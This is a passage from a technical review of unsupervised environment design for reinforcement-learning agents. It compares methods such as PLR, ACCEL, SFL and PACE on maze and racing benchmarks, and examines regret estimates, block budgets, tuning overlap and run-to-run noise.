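Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels at random, as DR does, instead of training a generator. It keeps a buffer of high-scoring levels and replays them, which the field calls curation. At the start of each episode, the algorithm replays a level from the buffer with probability p and otherwise draws a new one. The agent plays the level and learns from it, and the algorithm updates the level's score. When the buffer is full, a new level gets in only if it scores higher than the level with the lowest chance of replay.

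The chance of replaying a stored level is a weighted average of two distributions:

P = (1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_stale.

P_score favors levels with high scores, and P_stale favors levels that the agent has not played for a long time. Staleness matters because a level's score was computed when the agent last played it, and the agent has changed since then.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* describes PAIRED and PLR within one framework that has two teachers, one that generates levels and one that selects from levels already generated. PAIRED uses only the generator, while PLR combines the selector with a random generator. Learning to generate levels is slow because the generator's network has to be updated each time the agent changes, whereas a selector only has to re-score existing levels.

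### Estimating regret with one agent

PLR has no antagonist, so it scores levels with the agent's own predictions. The agents in these experiments learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that also trains a value function V. Given the current observation, V predicts the return from that point on. The prediction error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ),

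which is positive when things turn out better than V predicted.

The original PLR scored a level by the average size of the errors, regardless of sign. This measures surprise rather than regret. A sealed maze that the agent expected to solve gets a high score, although no policy could do better there. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* replaces this score with two others. One is positive value loss:

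PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 ),

where t and k run up to the final step T, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. If γλ is 1, the inner sum reduces to the return the agent actually got from step t onward minus the return V predicted. PVL is then the average amount by which the agent beat its own predictions.

The other score, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), compares the predictions with R_max, the highest return the agent has ever had on the level:

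MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ)).

PVL depends on the current policy, which may be a poor one. MaxMC removes part of this bias because a good early run still counts after the agent has got worse. But R_max is the best return so far, which may be lower than the best possible, and both scores depend on V. Four invented mazes illustrate the errors that can result. The best possible return is 0.9 on each of the first three, the predicted return stays constant through the episode, and there is no discounting.

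| Maze | Agent solves it | Predicted return | PVL | MaxMC | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered, but looks hard | always | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Half-learned | half the time | 0.45 | 0.225 on average | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Solvable, never solved | never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sealed, but looks solvable | never | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Both scores correctly give no weight to the sealed maze, and MaxMC is exact on the half-learned one. But both rank the mastered maze above the one the agent never solves, reversing the true order. The agent sees only a few tiles at a time, so V often fails to separate easy mazes from hard ones, and errors like the one in the first row are hard to avoid. In environments with randomness, MaxMC can also be too high, because a single lucky run may beat the best average any policy could achieve.

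### Why less data can be better

Even with exact regret scores, ordinary PLR would not train a minimax-regret policy, because the agent also learns from the random levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* puts a limit on the damage. Suppose every return lies between B⁻ and B⁺, the curator always picks the levels with the highest regret, and training has reached an equilibrium. Then the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most

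2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p).

A slightly different argument from the one in the paper shows where such a bound comes from. Let F(π) be a policy's average return on the curated levels and G(π) its average on the random ones. In equilibrium, the agent's policy π maximizes pF + (1 − p)G. Now take a policy π′ that is best on the curated levels alone. Since π does at least as well as π′ on the mixture,

p[F(π′) − F(π)] ≤ (1 − p)[G(π) − G(π′)] ≤ (1 − p)(B⁺ − B⁻).

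So π falls short of π′ on the curated levels by at most (B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)/p. Since π has its highest regret on those levels, its worst-case regret exceeds the minimum by at most the same amount. For p above one half, this bound is a little tighter than the published one.

At p = 0.5, the replay rate in the paper's experiments, both versions of the bound equal B⁺ − B⁻, the entire range of returns. Regret cannot exceed that range, so the bound is uninformative. At p = 0.95, the published bound allows an excess of a tenth of the range.

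The paper also gives an example in which the excess really is large. Here it is with numbers filled in, for p = 0.5 and a thousand levels:

| Policy | Rare level 1 | Rare level 2 | Each of the other 998 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Generalist 1 | 52 | 0 | 26 |
| Generalist 2 | 0 | 52 | 26 |

An agent that picks one of the two specialists at random has a regret of 50 on each rare level and 26 elsewhere. No policy has a lower maximum regret. If the curator splits its choices equally between the two rare levels, and half of all training episodes use random levels, a specialist's average reward in training is about 25 and a generalist's is 26, so the agent learns to be a generalist. If it alternates between the two generalists, its regret on each rare level is 74.

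If the agent trained only on the curated levels, a specialist would average 50 and a generalist 26, and the agent would learn the minimax-regret policy. Robust PLR therefore trains only on replayed levels. The agent still plays random levels so that the algorithm can score them, but these episodes do not update its network. At a replay rate of 0.5, robust PLR discards half of the training data, yet it beat ordinary PLR on the racing tracks after the same number of episodes.

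However, the robust policy does worse on randomly drawn levels. In this example, the specialists earn almost nothing on such a level, while the generalists earn 26, so a designer who expects random levels should keep the random data.

The proof also assumes that the curator can choose any level in Θ, but in practice it can choose only from a buffer of randomly drawn levels, which held 4,000 mazes in one typical set-up. If random sampling never produces a level like Four Rooms, the buffer will not contain one, and the agent's regret on such levels will not affect training. The theory favors worst-case training on unlikely levels, but random search is least likely to find those levels.

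### Better sources of new levels

Replay-Enhanced PAIRED, or REPAIRED, brings back PAIRED's generator to improve the supply of levels, and gives the protagonist and the antagonist each their own buffer. In some episodes, the generator builds a new level, both agents play it without learning, and the gap between their returns trains the generator. In the others, each agent learns from a level in its own buffer. Because the generator and the curators all favor high-regret levels, *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* can prove that the protagonist plays a minimax-regret policy at equilibrium, with no excess term. In practice, REPAIRED did better than PAIRED but worse than robust PLR, which has a cruder generator.

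*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* introduces ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which makes new levels by changing old ones. After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to a copy, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited copy without learning from it, and ACCEL adds the copy to the buffer if its positive value loss is high enough. In the maze, ACCEL starts with empty rooms. Edits build up over many generations, so the search can reach layouts that a single random draw would almost never produce.

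This works if small edits usually cause small changes in regret, which the paper states as its key assumption. The assumption can't hold everywhere in a maze, since one more block may seal off the goal and reduce regret to zero. But most of the 169 tiles are not on the only route to the goal, and the algorithm discards edited copies that score badly. A more serious limitation is that the search has to pass through intermediate levels that also score well. If a layout becomes difficult only when the last of twenty blocks is in place, the first nineteen don't raise the score, so the algorithm doesn't select for them.

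Unless the software limits the number of blocks, ACCEL's repeated edits can give a maze more blocks than the random generator is allowed to place. ACCEL would then search a larger parameter space Θ than the methods it is compared with, possibly one that includes the Labyrinth.

The paper notes that ACCEL inherits robust PLR's guarantee at equilibrium. It inherits the same conditions, too.

### Repairing the learned generator

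Random search with curation outperformed PAIRED within a year, although PAIRED is the method closest to the theory. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues investigated why in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023). PAIRED's generator is hard to train because it gets a single reward after placing every object in a maze, and the two agents that determine this reward keep changing.

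The researchers identified two failures. In the maze, the generator's choices became less varied and its mazes grew sparser over time. In car racing, the generator found tracks early on that suited the antagonist but not the protagonist. The protagonist never caught up, so the generator could keep earning a reward from very simple tracks. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive around a plain circular track that the antagonist drove easily, even though both agents had the same algorithm and data.

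To counter the loss of variety, Mediratta and colleagues gave all three networks an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping choices random. They also trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist's actions to help it catch up, and in some runs the antagonist imitated the protagonist too. The table shows average scores on unseen Formula 1 tracks and the share of test mazes solved.

| Training space | PAIRED | With entropy bonus | With bonus and imitation | Curation method |
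|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race tracks | 26 | 498 | 641 (two-way) | 531 (robust PLR) |
| Mazes, 25 blocks | 24% | 45% | 59% (one-way) | 64% (robust PLR) |
| Mazes, 0 to 60 blocks | 21% | 52% | 47% (one-way) | 61% (ACCEL) |

The gains are large, but no single combination was best in every environment. Two-way imitation was best on the tracks but worse than one-way imitation in the 25-block mazes. The bonus alone worked best in the 0-to-60-block mazes. Imitation without the bonus reduced the score in the 25-block mazes to 18 percent. The researchers chose their settings partly based on performance in three mazes and three tracks that are also in the test sets. This made little difference to the comparison. Without those three mazes, the 25-block averages are 23 percent for PAIRED, 58 percent for the repaired version and 63 percent for robust PLR.

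The repairs to PAIRED move it further from the setting its theorem covers. An entropy bonus rewards the generator for variety as well as regret. Two-way imitation makes the antagonist behave more like the protagonist, which shrinks the performance gap that the algorithm uses to estimate regret. The best racing agent was therefore trained in a game whose equilibrium the theorem does not describe.

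Mediratta and colleagues also replaced PAIRED's generator with ACCEL's random edits but kept the gap between two agents as the score. In the maze, this did worse than ACCEL with positive value loss. The result casts doubt on the two-agent estimate itself, even though a second agent seems a more direct way to estimate regret.

Li, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design*, drop regret from the generator's reward. They argue that regret measures the most an agent could gain on a level, not how much it will gain from training there. In a lunar-landing game, levels with higher regret tended to produce larger improvements after 10,000 training steps, but the relationship was very noisy. Their generator's reward is the agent's return after training on a level minus its return before. Computing this requires only an old copy of the agent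 instead of an antagonist. However, when the agent stops improving, the generator gets no reward on any level, even if the agent's regret is still high, so a lack of reward doesn't show that the agent is robust.

### What the scores actually select

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether the usual scores pick out useful levels. They tested mainly in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot navigates an 11-by-11-metre map with a laser scanner. They took the best agent from PLR with MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels, split equally into ten bands from never solved to always solved. They then had the agent play the levels again and compared the scores with the agent's success rate.

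They also compared the scores with what they call learnability:

p(1 − p),

where p is now the agent's success rate on the level, not the replay probability. The first factor is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. Learnability is zero on levels that the agent always or never solves, and highest, at 0.25, on levels it solves half the time.

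MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with success rate, whereas true regret falls as success rises. Positive value loss had a weak correlation with learnability, but it varied so much that many mastered levels scored as high as half-learned ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value predictions are the cause, as in the first row of the invented mazes above.

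The contents of the buffers are the more striking evidence. These figures are averages over training, from three runs of each method:

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 94% | 95% |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
| Random sample | 0.01 | 69% | 99% |
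| Selected by learnability | 0.22 | 59% | 61% |

The agents could already solve most of the levels in their buffers. Their average success rates were higher on these levels than on the random sample, probably in part because the scores filter out impossible levels. But the average learnability of the buffers' levels was at most barely higher than that of the random sample.

In Sampling for Learnability (SFL), the researchers' own method, the current agent plays thousands of random levels at regular intervals without learning from them. The algorithm keeps the levels with the highest learnability, and the agent trains on them, usually together with fresh random levels, until the next round of sampling. In the maze, each round tested 25,000 levels and kept 1,000. This extra play adds little time on a modern graphics processor. A maze run took 28.5 minutes with SFL, 28.2 with DR and 39.3 with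 robust PLR.

Rutherford and colleagues compared the methods using a direct test of robustness instead of a few hand-drawn levels. They drew 10,000 random levels, removed the impossible ones, and had each agent play every remaining level ten times. Each agent then replayed the few percent of levels on which it had done worst. Some levels end up in that group through bad luck, so counting the original attempts would make the agent look weaker than it is. The average success rate on the replays is a version of conditional value at risk, a measure from finance.

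Against DR, the established methods came off badly:

- **Robot, alone:** all methods had similar success rates over the full 10,000 levels, and SFL did best on the worst levels.
- **Four robots together:** PLR and ACCEL failed to beat DR, while SFL beat all of them.
- **Mazes with up to 60 blocks:** most methods, including DR, did about equally well on the hand-drawn tests, but SFL was clearly ahead on the worst random levels.
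- **Mazes with up to 30 blocks:** there was little difference between any of the methods, DR included.

The paper plots these results as curves, and its only tabulated comparison with DR is of running times. SFL also beat DR and PLR in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world with millions of rule sets. The researchers spent 60 tuning runs on SFL, compared with 90 on PLR and 270 on ACCEL, so more tuning does not explain SFL's lead.

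Further experiments suggest that the problem is the estimates of regret, rather than regret itself. For the single robot, Rutherford and colleagues ran SFL's procedure with a score of one minus the success rate, using only solvable levels. This score comes close to true regret, and the resulting agents performed as well as SFL's. When they allowed impossible levels, the same score did poorly, since it can't distinguish an impossible level from one the agent hasn't learned yet. Replacing MaxMC with learnability improved both PLR and ACCEL.

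However, learnability is not a better estimate of regret. If success earns 1 and failure 0, an agent that solves a level 10 percent of the time has a regret of 0.9, and one that solves it 90 percent of the time has a regret of 0.1, but learnability is 0.09 in both cases. Learnability is zero on a solvable level that the agent never solves, where regret is highest. SFL would therefore have nothing to select for an agent that always solved every level but one and always failed that one. SFL also works only in deterministic environments where each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, although the researchers suggest using the variance of returns in other settings.

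In the maze, SFL did slightly better when half of its training levels were random than when none were. The bound above guarantees nothing for this mixture, yet the agents trained on it did best on the worst-case test. But that test covers the worst of 10,000 randomly drawn levels, so it gives little information about unlikely levels and none about levels outside Θ.

*DiscoGen* (2026), which generates research tasks for systems that try to discover new learning algorithms, builds its environment-design task on SFL's code. The paper describes regret as theoretically principled, and positive value loss and learnability as empirically motivated.

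### Are these minimax-regret agents?

In a very small problem, a computer can calculate the regret of every policy on every level, which can confirm that an agent's worst-case regret is low. Nobody can confirm this in the maze, because it would require finding the agent's worst level in Θ, and the training methods have not solved that problem.

It is easier to show that worst-case regret is high, because one bad level is enough. In Mediratta and colleagues' runs, ACCEL agents failed on Sixteen Rooms 36 percent of the time. By the earlier count of blocks, that maze lies inside the 60-block space. An agent that knew the layout could earn at least 0.8 there, so these agents had an average regret of roughly 0.3 or more on a level the guarantee is supposed to cover. This doesn't prove that they missed the minimax-regret policy, because the lowest achievable worst-case regret in this space is unknown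 and may be above 0.3.

"Minimax regret" therefore describes the goal that inspired PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL, but the agents they produce have not been shown to achieve it. The experiments compare different ways of choosing practice levels. If a robust PLR agent does better than a DR agent on a new maze, this is evidence that its practice was more useful, but only weak evidence for minimax regret as a decision rule.

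## Do the agents solve mazes they never trained on?

Agents trained with UED often solve new mazes, and those trained with the better UED algorithms solve more than DR agents do. But the number of blocks the generator may place affects scores about as much as the choice of algorithm, and the first published comparison varied both at once.

### The first results

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED, minimax training and DR on six mazes. They trained five agents per method, using different random seeds, and gave every agent ten attempts at each maze. Two of the mazes differed from the training levels only in their number of blocks. Agents from all three methods did well on these, although minimax agents did significantly worse on the one with 50 blocks. Four Rooms was also fairly easy, since an almost straight path usually leads to the goal.

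Sixteen Rooms, the Labyrinth and a level called Maze require much longer routes. Maze is a binary tree, so its passages keep forking and the agent has to back out of dead ends. PAIRED had a large lead on all three levels. Its agents solved the Labyrinth in 40 percent of attempts and Maze in 18 percent. Minimax agents solved them in 10 percent and 0 percent, and DR agents never solved either. The researchers attribute PAIRED's lead to its adversary, which lines blocks up into walls, so the agents often see views like those inside a real maze, although the adversary was given no definition of a maze.

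*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* reports a larger comparison, with ten training runs per method and eight test mazes. Three of the mazes come from the earlier test set. Labyrinth 2 is a rotated copy of the Labyrinth, Maze 2 is another binary tree, and Sixteen Rooms 2 has fewer doorways than the original. PerfectMaze generates a new loop-free maze for every attempt, and Large Corridor hides the goal at the end of a randomly chosen corridor. Every method had a budget of 25 blocks and trained for 250 million steps. These are the average returns:

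| Test maze | DR | PAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Labyrinth 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Maze 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Large Corridor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Sixteen Rooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Sixteen Rooms 2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

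Minimax training averaged a return of 0.0, and REPAIRED averaged 0.4. Returns are lower for slow solutions than for quick ones, so they are not directly comparable with the success rates from 2020. Still, the order has changed, with DR now scoring twice as high as PAIRED and robust PLR scoring highest.

Robust PLR's mean rose to 0.7 with 500 million steps, which give it as many updates as DR gets from 250 million. In this comparison, with equal updates, its lead over both DR and ordinary PLR was statistically significant. Both versions of PLR also overtook the original PAIRED agents well before 250 million steps, although those agents had trained for 3 billion.

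### Twenty-five blocks or fifty

The appendix to *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* reports that the DR baseline in Dennis and colleagues' 2020 paper had a budget of 25 blocks, while PAIRED's adversary had 50. This difference changes how the 2020 result should be read. Their paper describes the baseline only as placing the agent, the goal and the blocks uniformly at random. One of the paper's four conference reviewers complained that it lacked a detailed analysis of the results, but none asked how many blocks the baseline used.

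With 50 blocks for both methods, DR outperformed PAIRED. After 500 million steps, DR and all the replay methods succeeded on nearly every attempt at most of the test mazes. The exceptions were Maze and PerfectMaze, where the methods did not differ markedly. The researchers concluded that the 50-block space was too easy to show differences between the methods, and used 25 blocks for their main experiments.

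That choice is sensible for comparing algorithms, but the appendix is more useful than the main results to a designer who wants an agent that can solve mazes. It shows that doubling one number and sampling at random was enough for most of these tests.

The number of random blocks determines how often they form walls. Twenty-five random placements cover about 14 percent of the free tiles, and 50 cover about 26 percent. The Labyrinth's walls cover a little over 40 percent, by the earlier estimate. An agent trained with 25 blocks mostly sees open floor with isolated obstacles and can often reach the goal by heading roughly toward it. With 50 blocks, some random mazes contain dead ends and force detours.

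The way DR draws levels from a fixed space can matter too. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* includes a small experiment on a 7 by 7 grid where touching lava ends the episode. Two random generators each placed up to 20 lava tiles. One drew the number of tiles from a binomial distribution, which makes extreme numbers rare, while the other picked a number from 0 to 20. On test grids with 10 lava tiles, DR agents scored 0.12 with the first generator and 0.33 with the second. With 20 tiles, they scored 0.06 and 0.23. The experiment had only five runs and large errors, but the differences are similar in size to those between DR and the more elaborate methods in the maze.

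We can't determine from the 2020 experiment how much of PAIRED's original lead came from its adversary, but the later experiment suggests that little of it did. An adversary with 50 blocks could have learned to build any maze the random generator builds, but agents trained on its mazes did worse than those trained on random ones.

These results don't show that choosing levels cleverly is useless. The 50-block agents trained for twice as long as those in the table above, so DR's improvement can't all be credited to the extra blocks. Near-perfect scores can also hide real differences between methods, but that doesn't apply to Maze and PerfectMaze, where a better method had plenty of room to score higher and none clearly did.

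The more important defence of UED is that it helps designers who don't know what the test mazes look like. Someone who has seen them knows that they are dense and can raise the block budget to match. A designer who hasn't seen them might well choose a budget of 25, and in that space robust PLR scored 0.6 while DR scored 0.4. Curation partly made up for the poor choice of parameters by keeping the rare random mazes that happened to have structure. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* similarly concludes from the 50-block runs that adapting the training distribution matters. But the runs are equally good evidence that a person who knows how the distribution should change can adapt it by hand, without extra computation.

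### Which of the test mazes lie outside the space?

We can use the earlier block counts to sort the test mazes by kind of novelty. The table below assumes one-tile corridors and the usual 15 by 15 grid, except in the last row. It includes a budget of 100 placements, which a more recent experiment used.

| Test maze | Blocks needed | 25 placements | 50 or 60 placements | 100 placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
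| Four Rooms | 21 | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely |
| 50 scattered blocks | 50 | out of range | unlikely | unlikely |
| Sixteen Rooms | 45 | out of range | unlikely | unlikely |
| Sixteen Rooms 2 | 46 to 54 | out of range | depends on the doorways | unlikely |
| Corridor mazes, if free of loops | at least 48 | out of range | depends on the layout | unlikely |
| Labyrinth, Labyrinth 2 | 69 to 72 | out of range | out of range | unlikely |
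| Maze, Maze 2, Maze 3 | about 72 | out of range | out of range | unlikely |
| PerfectMaze on a larger grid | more than 100 | out of range | out of range | out of range |

The range for Sixteen Rooms 2 follows from the original's 24 doorways. Closing a doorway adds a block, and 16 rooms need at least 15 doorways to stay connected.

In the 25-block experiment, all eight test mazes were probably outside Θ, where the minimax-regret guarantee doesn't apply even in theory. DR agents still scored 0.9 on Sixteen Rooms, which has almost twice as many blocks as any level they had trained on. A maze outside Θ isn't necessarily hard. Sixteen Rooms has so many doorways that an agent can usually keep moving toward the goal, whereas a wrong turn in Maze may add dozens of steps.

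In the 2020 comparison, Sixteen Rooms was inside PAIRED's parameter space but outside DR's. Labyrinth and Maze were outside both, so PAIRED's success on them was out-of-range transfer.

None of these mazes is a new-feature level, so success on them is evidence only of skill at navigation among blocks.

### Denser and larger mazes

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* switched to a generator that draws a number between 0 and 60 and places that many blocks. Its 12 test mazes include most of the earlier ones. Each method had five training runs, with 100 attempts per maze. ACCEL, which edits stored levels, appears twice in the results, once started from empty rooms and once from random mazes. "PLR" in this paper means robust PLR.

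| Method | All 12 mazes | Labyrinth | Maze | PerfectMaze (medium) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 62% | 45% | 43% | 45% |
| Robust PLR | 71% | 55% | 54% | 62% |
| ACCEL, from random mazes | 88% | 97% | 52% | 88% |
| ACCEL, from empty rooms | 90% | 86% | 72% | 93% |

The paper also lists PAIRED at 39 percent and minimax training at 5 percent. Those figures come from the earlier study's agents, so they can't be fairly compared with the rest.

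To test whether editing was responsible for ACCEL's lead, the researchers ran an extra experiment in which they replaced the edited levels with an equal number of new random ones and trained for half as long. The average success rate on 11 mazes was 58 percent without editing and 79 percent with it. Editing clearly helped, but the reason is uncertain because ACCEL's training mazes had many more blocks and longer solutions than those of the other methods. If its edits could take a maze past 60 blocks, part of the gain came from a larger parameter space, and the comparison has the same flaw as the one from 2020.

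The same agents then attempted PerfectMaze on a 51 by 51 grid, the clearest out-of-range test in the maze literature. With one-tile corridors, such a maze contains 1,152 blocks, while the training generator could place up to 60. The agents had more than 5,000 steps per attempt, compared with 250 in training. ACCEL agents solved 53 percent of these mazes and robust PLR agents 25 percent, and all the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a strategy that works in mazes of any size.

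On a grid of 101 by 101 tiles, ACCEL solved 7 or 8 percent of mazes, depending on its starting levels, and both DR and robust PLR solved 4 percent. Even the best method's success rate fell steeply with size. A perfect wall-follower would solve a loop-free maze of any size, given enough time, so these agents had learned wall-following only approximately. A small chance of losing the wall at each junction hardly matters in a small maze but adds up over thousands of steps.

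### How reliable are the scores?

Researchers have usually tuned their methods on mazes much like the test mazes, and sometimes on the test mazes themselves. For the 25-block experiments, *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* reports choosing the training settings by average return on Sixteen Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, three of the eight mazes in its results.

The overlap doesn't seem to have determined the ranking. Without those three mazes, the averages are about 0.6 for robust PLR, 0.4 for DR and 0.1 for PAIRED. But three of the remaining five mazes closely resemble the tuning mazes. Only PerfectMaze and Large Corridor have a different design. Robust PLR averages 0.7 on these two, DR 0.5 and PAIRED 0.15. The ranking is the same, but it is now based on only two kinds of maze.

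The larger test set has the same problem. Its 12 mazes cover only about seven designs, since they include two labyrinths, three binary trees, two sets of sixteen rooms and two corridor mazes. Five of the 12 are labyrinths or binary trees, so a method that happens to suit long, narrow passages gains a lot in the average score, and nobody chose these proportions to match a real task.

Chance in training is a bigger worry. Scores on the hard mazes vary so much from run to run that they are close to all-or-nothing. In the ACCEL paper, DR solves the Labyrinth 45 percent of the time, with a standard error of 23 points. The largest standard error possible with five runs and that average is about 25 points, which would require nearly every agent to succeed always or never. The average therefore means that roughly half of the training runs produced an agent that could solve the Labyrinth, not that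 a typical agent solves it 45 percent of the time.

If so, more attempts per agent add almost no information, and the sample size is the number of runs. Suppose PAIRED's 40 percent success rate on the Labyrinth in 2020 came from two of its five agents always solving it and the other three never solving it, while none of the five DR agents ever did. If the two methods were equally good and two of the ten agents succeeded, both would be PAIRED agents by chance 2 times in 9. The later experiments are much better evidence because they used more runs and more mazes.

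ACCEL's results give a sense of how noisy these scores are. In the shorter experiment on editing, ACCEL agents that started from random mazes had a success rate of 78 percent on Maze and 50 percent on Maze 2. Agents from the main experiment, which trained for twice as long, scored 52 percent on Maze and 93 percent on Maze 2. Further training is unlikely to have made agents much worse at one binary tree and much better at another, so different seeds probably account for most of the change.

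Results also differ between research groups. ACCEL averaged 88 to 90 percent in the original paper. Mediratta and colleagues measured 61 percent with the same limit of 60 blocks, and ACCEL scored 65 percent in a 2026 reimplementation that used a different space. The test sets and settings differ, but a drop of 25 points is larger than most of the gaps these papers report between methods.

The studies also differ in what the agent can see. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* describes a view of 7 by 7 tiles, nearly twice as many as in the 2020 experiments. Comparisons are therefore safest between results in the same table.

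### Faster code and newer methods

Much of this uncertainty came from how long training took. In 2021, a DR run of 250 million steps took about 40 hours on one graphics processor, a PLR run 100 hours and a PAIRED run 160 hours. The main maze experiments in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* took roughly 18,300 hours in total. Two software libraries, *minimax* (2023) and *JaxUED* (2024), implement the mazes and the training methods in JAX, a framework that can run thousands of simulated steps in parallel on the processor that trains the network. Using this kind of code, Rutherford and colleagues could train a maze agent in about half an hour.

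DR has looked stronger since then, including in the 60-block comparison by Rutherford and colleagues. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, ran ten seeds of each method in JaxUED, for about 246 million steps, and tested the agents on 12 mazes with the same designs as ACCEL's. These are the success rates:

| Test maze | DR | PLR | Robust PLR | ACCEL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen Rooms | 79% | 54% | 52% | 93% | 82% |
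| Sixteen Rooms, fewer doorways | 45% | 89% | 97% | 69% | 73% |
| Labyrinth | 68% | 75% | 72% | 61% | 94% |
| Maze | 58% | 75% | 46% | 87% | 95% |
| PerfectMaze (medium) | 30% | 37% | 34% | 35% | 36% |
| All 12 mazes | 60% | 70% | 65% | 65% | 83% |

DR finished only 5 points behind robust PLR and ACCEL, and ordinary PLR beat robust PLR. In Sixteen Rooms, DR led robust PLR by 27 points but trailed it by 52 after some doorways were closed.

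The training mazes in this experiment were unusually dense. The generator made 100 random block placements, which cover about 74 tiles on average, or 44 percent of the grid. The Labyrinth and Maze are therefore inside the parameter space and have a typical number of blocks; only the arrangement of those blocks is unlikely. Many of the training mazes probably had no route to the goal, because on a very large grid the open floor splits into disconnected regions once random blocks cover more than about 41 percent of the grid. This may be one reason why DR did no better here than with 0 to 60 blocks.

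PACE, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, scores a level by how far one trial update on it would move the agent's parameters. Levels that would change the agent a lot go into the buffer for replay. If θ_old and θ_new are the network's parameters before and after the trial update, and α is the size of the learning step, the score is

S = (1/α) × ‖θ_new − θ_old‖².

The justification is a first-order approximation. For a small step along the gradient of the training objective, the parameters change by α times the gradient, and the expected improvement is the gradient multiplied by that change, which equals S. The agents, however, learn with PPO, which makes several passes over the same data and limits how much the policy can change. The researchers present the derivation only as motivation. A noisy gradient can also produce a large update that changes the agent's parameters without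 improving the agent.

PACE had the best average in this experiment by 13 points, but its lead is less certain than it looks. The confidence intervals overlap for the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. That mean was 96 percent for PACE (interval 80 to nearly 100) and 81 percent for PLR (61 to 95). Yuan and colleagues also used the 12 test mazes to choose among 210 combinations of three settings. Training new agents with the chosen settings would remove the luck of particular seeds, but the settings would still have been chosen to suit these 12 mazes.

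The 51 by 51 maze wasn't part of that tuning set, and PACE solved 72 percent of those, well ahead of the other methods and the highest success rate here on a maze of that size. The same agents solved only 36 percent of the medium PerfectMaze levels, probably because of the time limits. If the medium maze measures 21 by 21 tiles, as it does in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, it has 199 open tiles, and an agent that follows the wall through every passage and back needs almost 400 moves, plus turns. Yuan and colleagues allowed 250 steps. In the large maze they allowed 3,000 steps for 1,249 open tiles, which is almost twice as many steps per tile. The agents may therefore have scored low on the medium maze because they were slow, even if they could have found the goal eventually.

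Yuan and colleagues ran a second comparison in Craftax, a survival game with randomly generated worlds. On 20 held-out worlds, PACE earned an average reward of 31.2, compared with 27.7 for DR, 25.4 for PLR, 23.8 for robust PLR and 22.7 for ACCEL. In the main text, they describe robust PLR as the strongest of the older methods in Craftax, but DR scored higher in their detailed results. They also used these 20 worlds for tuning.

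*TRACED* (2025) keeps the regret estimate but adds to it the error of a learned model that predicts what happens next in a level. It also favors levels where practice improves the agent's results on other levels. The Labyrinth and the binary-tree mazes are outside its generator's range too, so good results on them would be the same kind of evidence as ACCEL's.

Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, address the different problem of training an agent when only a few levels are available. Their method, SHED, trains a teacher that picks the next training level based on the agent's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, supplies artificial records of how agents improve, so the teacher needs fewer real ones.

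Li and colleagues trained each agent on just 50 levels. In the maze, the agent saw only 3 by 3 tiles and trained for 400,000 steps, less than a five-hundredth of the usual amount. The teacher specified features such as the maze's size and structure, and ChatGPT drew a layout to fit. The paper's curves show that SHED had the highest average reward on the maze tests over five runs, ahead of ACCEL, PAIRED and DR. A version of SHED without the diffusion model only matched ACCEL.

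The comparison favors SHED, whose teacher had already trained on about 2,500 levels with earlier agents. ACCEL needs many rounds of editing to build complex mazes, and it had far fewer updates per agent than in its original experiments. Li and colleagues consider the teacher's training worthwhile when someone has many agents to train.

The researchers tested the agents on randomly sampled mazes that they had kept out of training, none of them designed by hand. This avoids relying on a few favorite test levels, but it means the result is about ordinary levels. Since a language model generated the mazes from a short description, nobody can count blocks to work out which layouts the parameter space contains.

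## Do they drive racing tracks that the generator could not draw?

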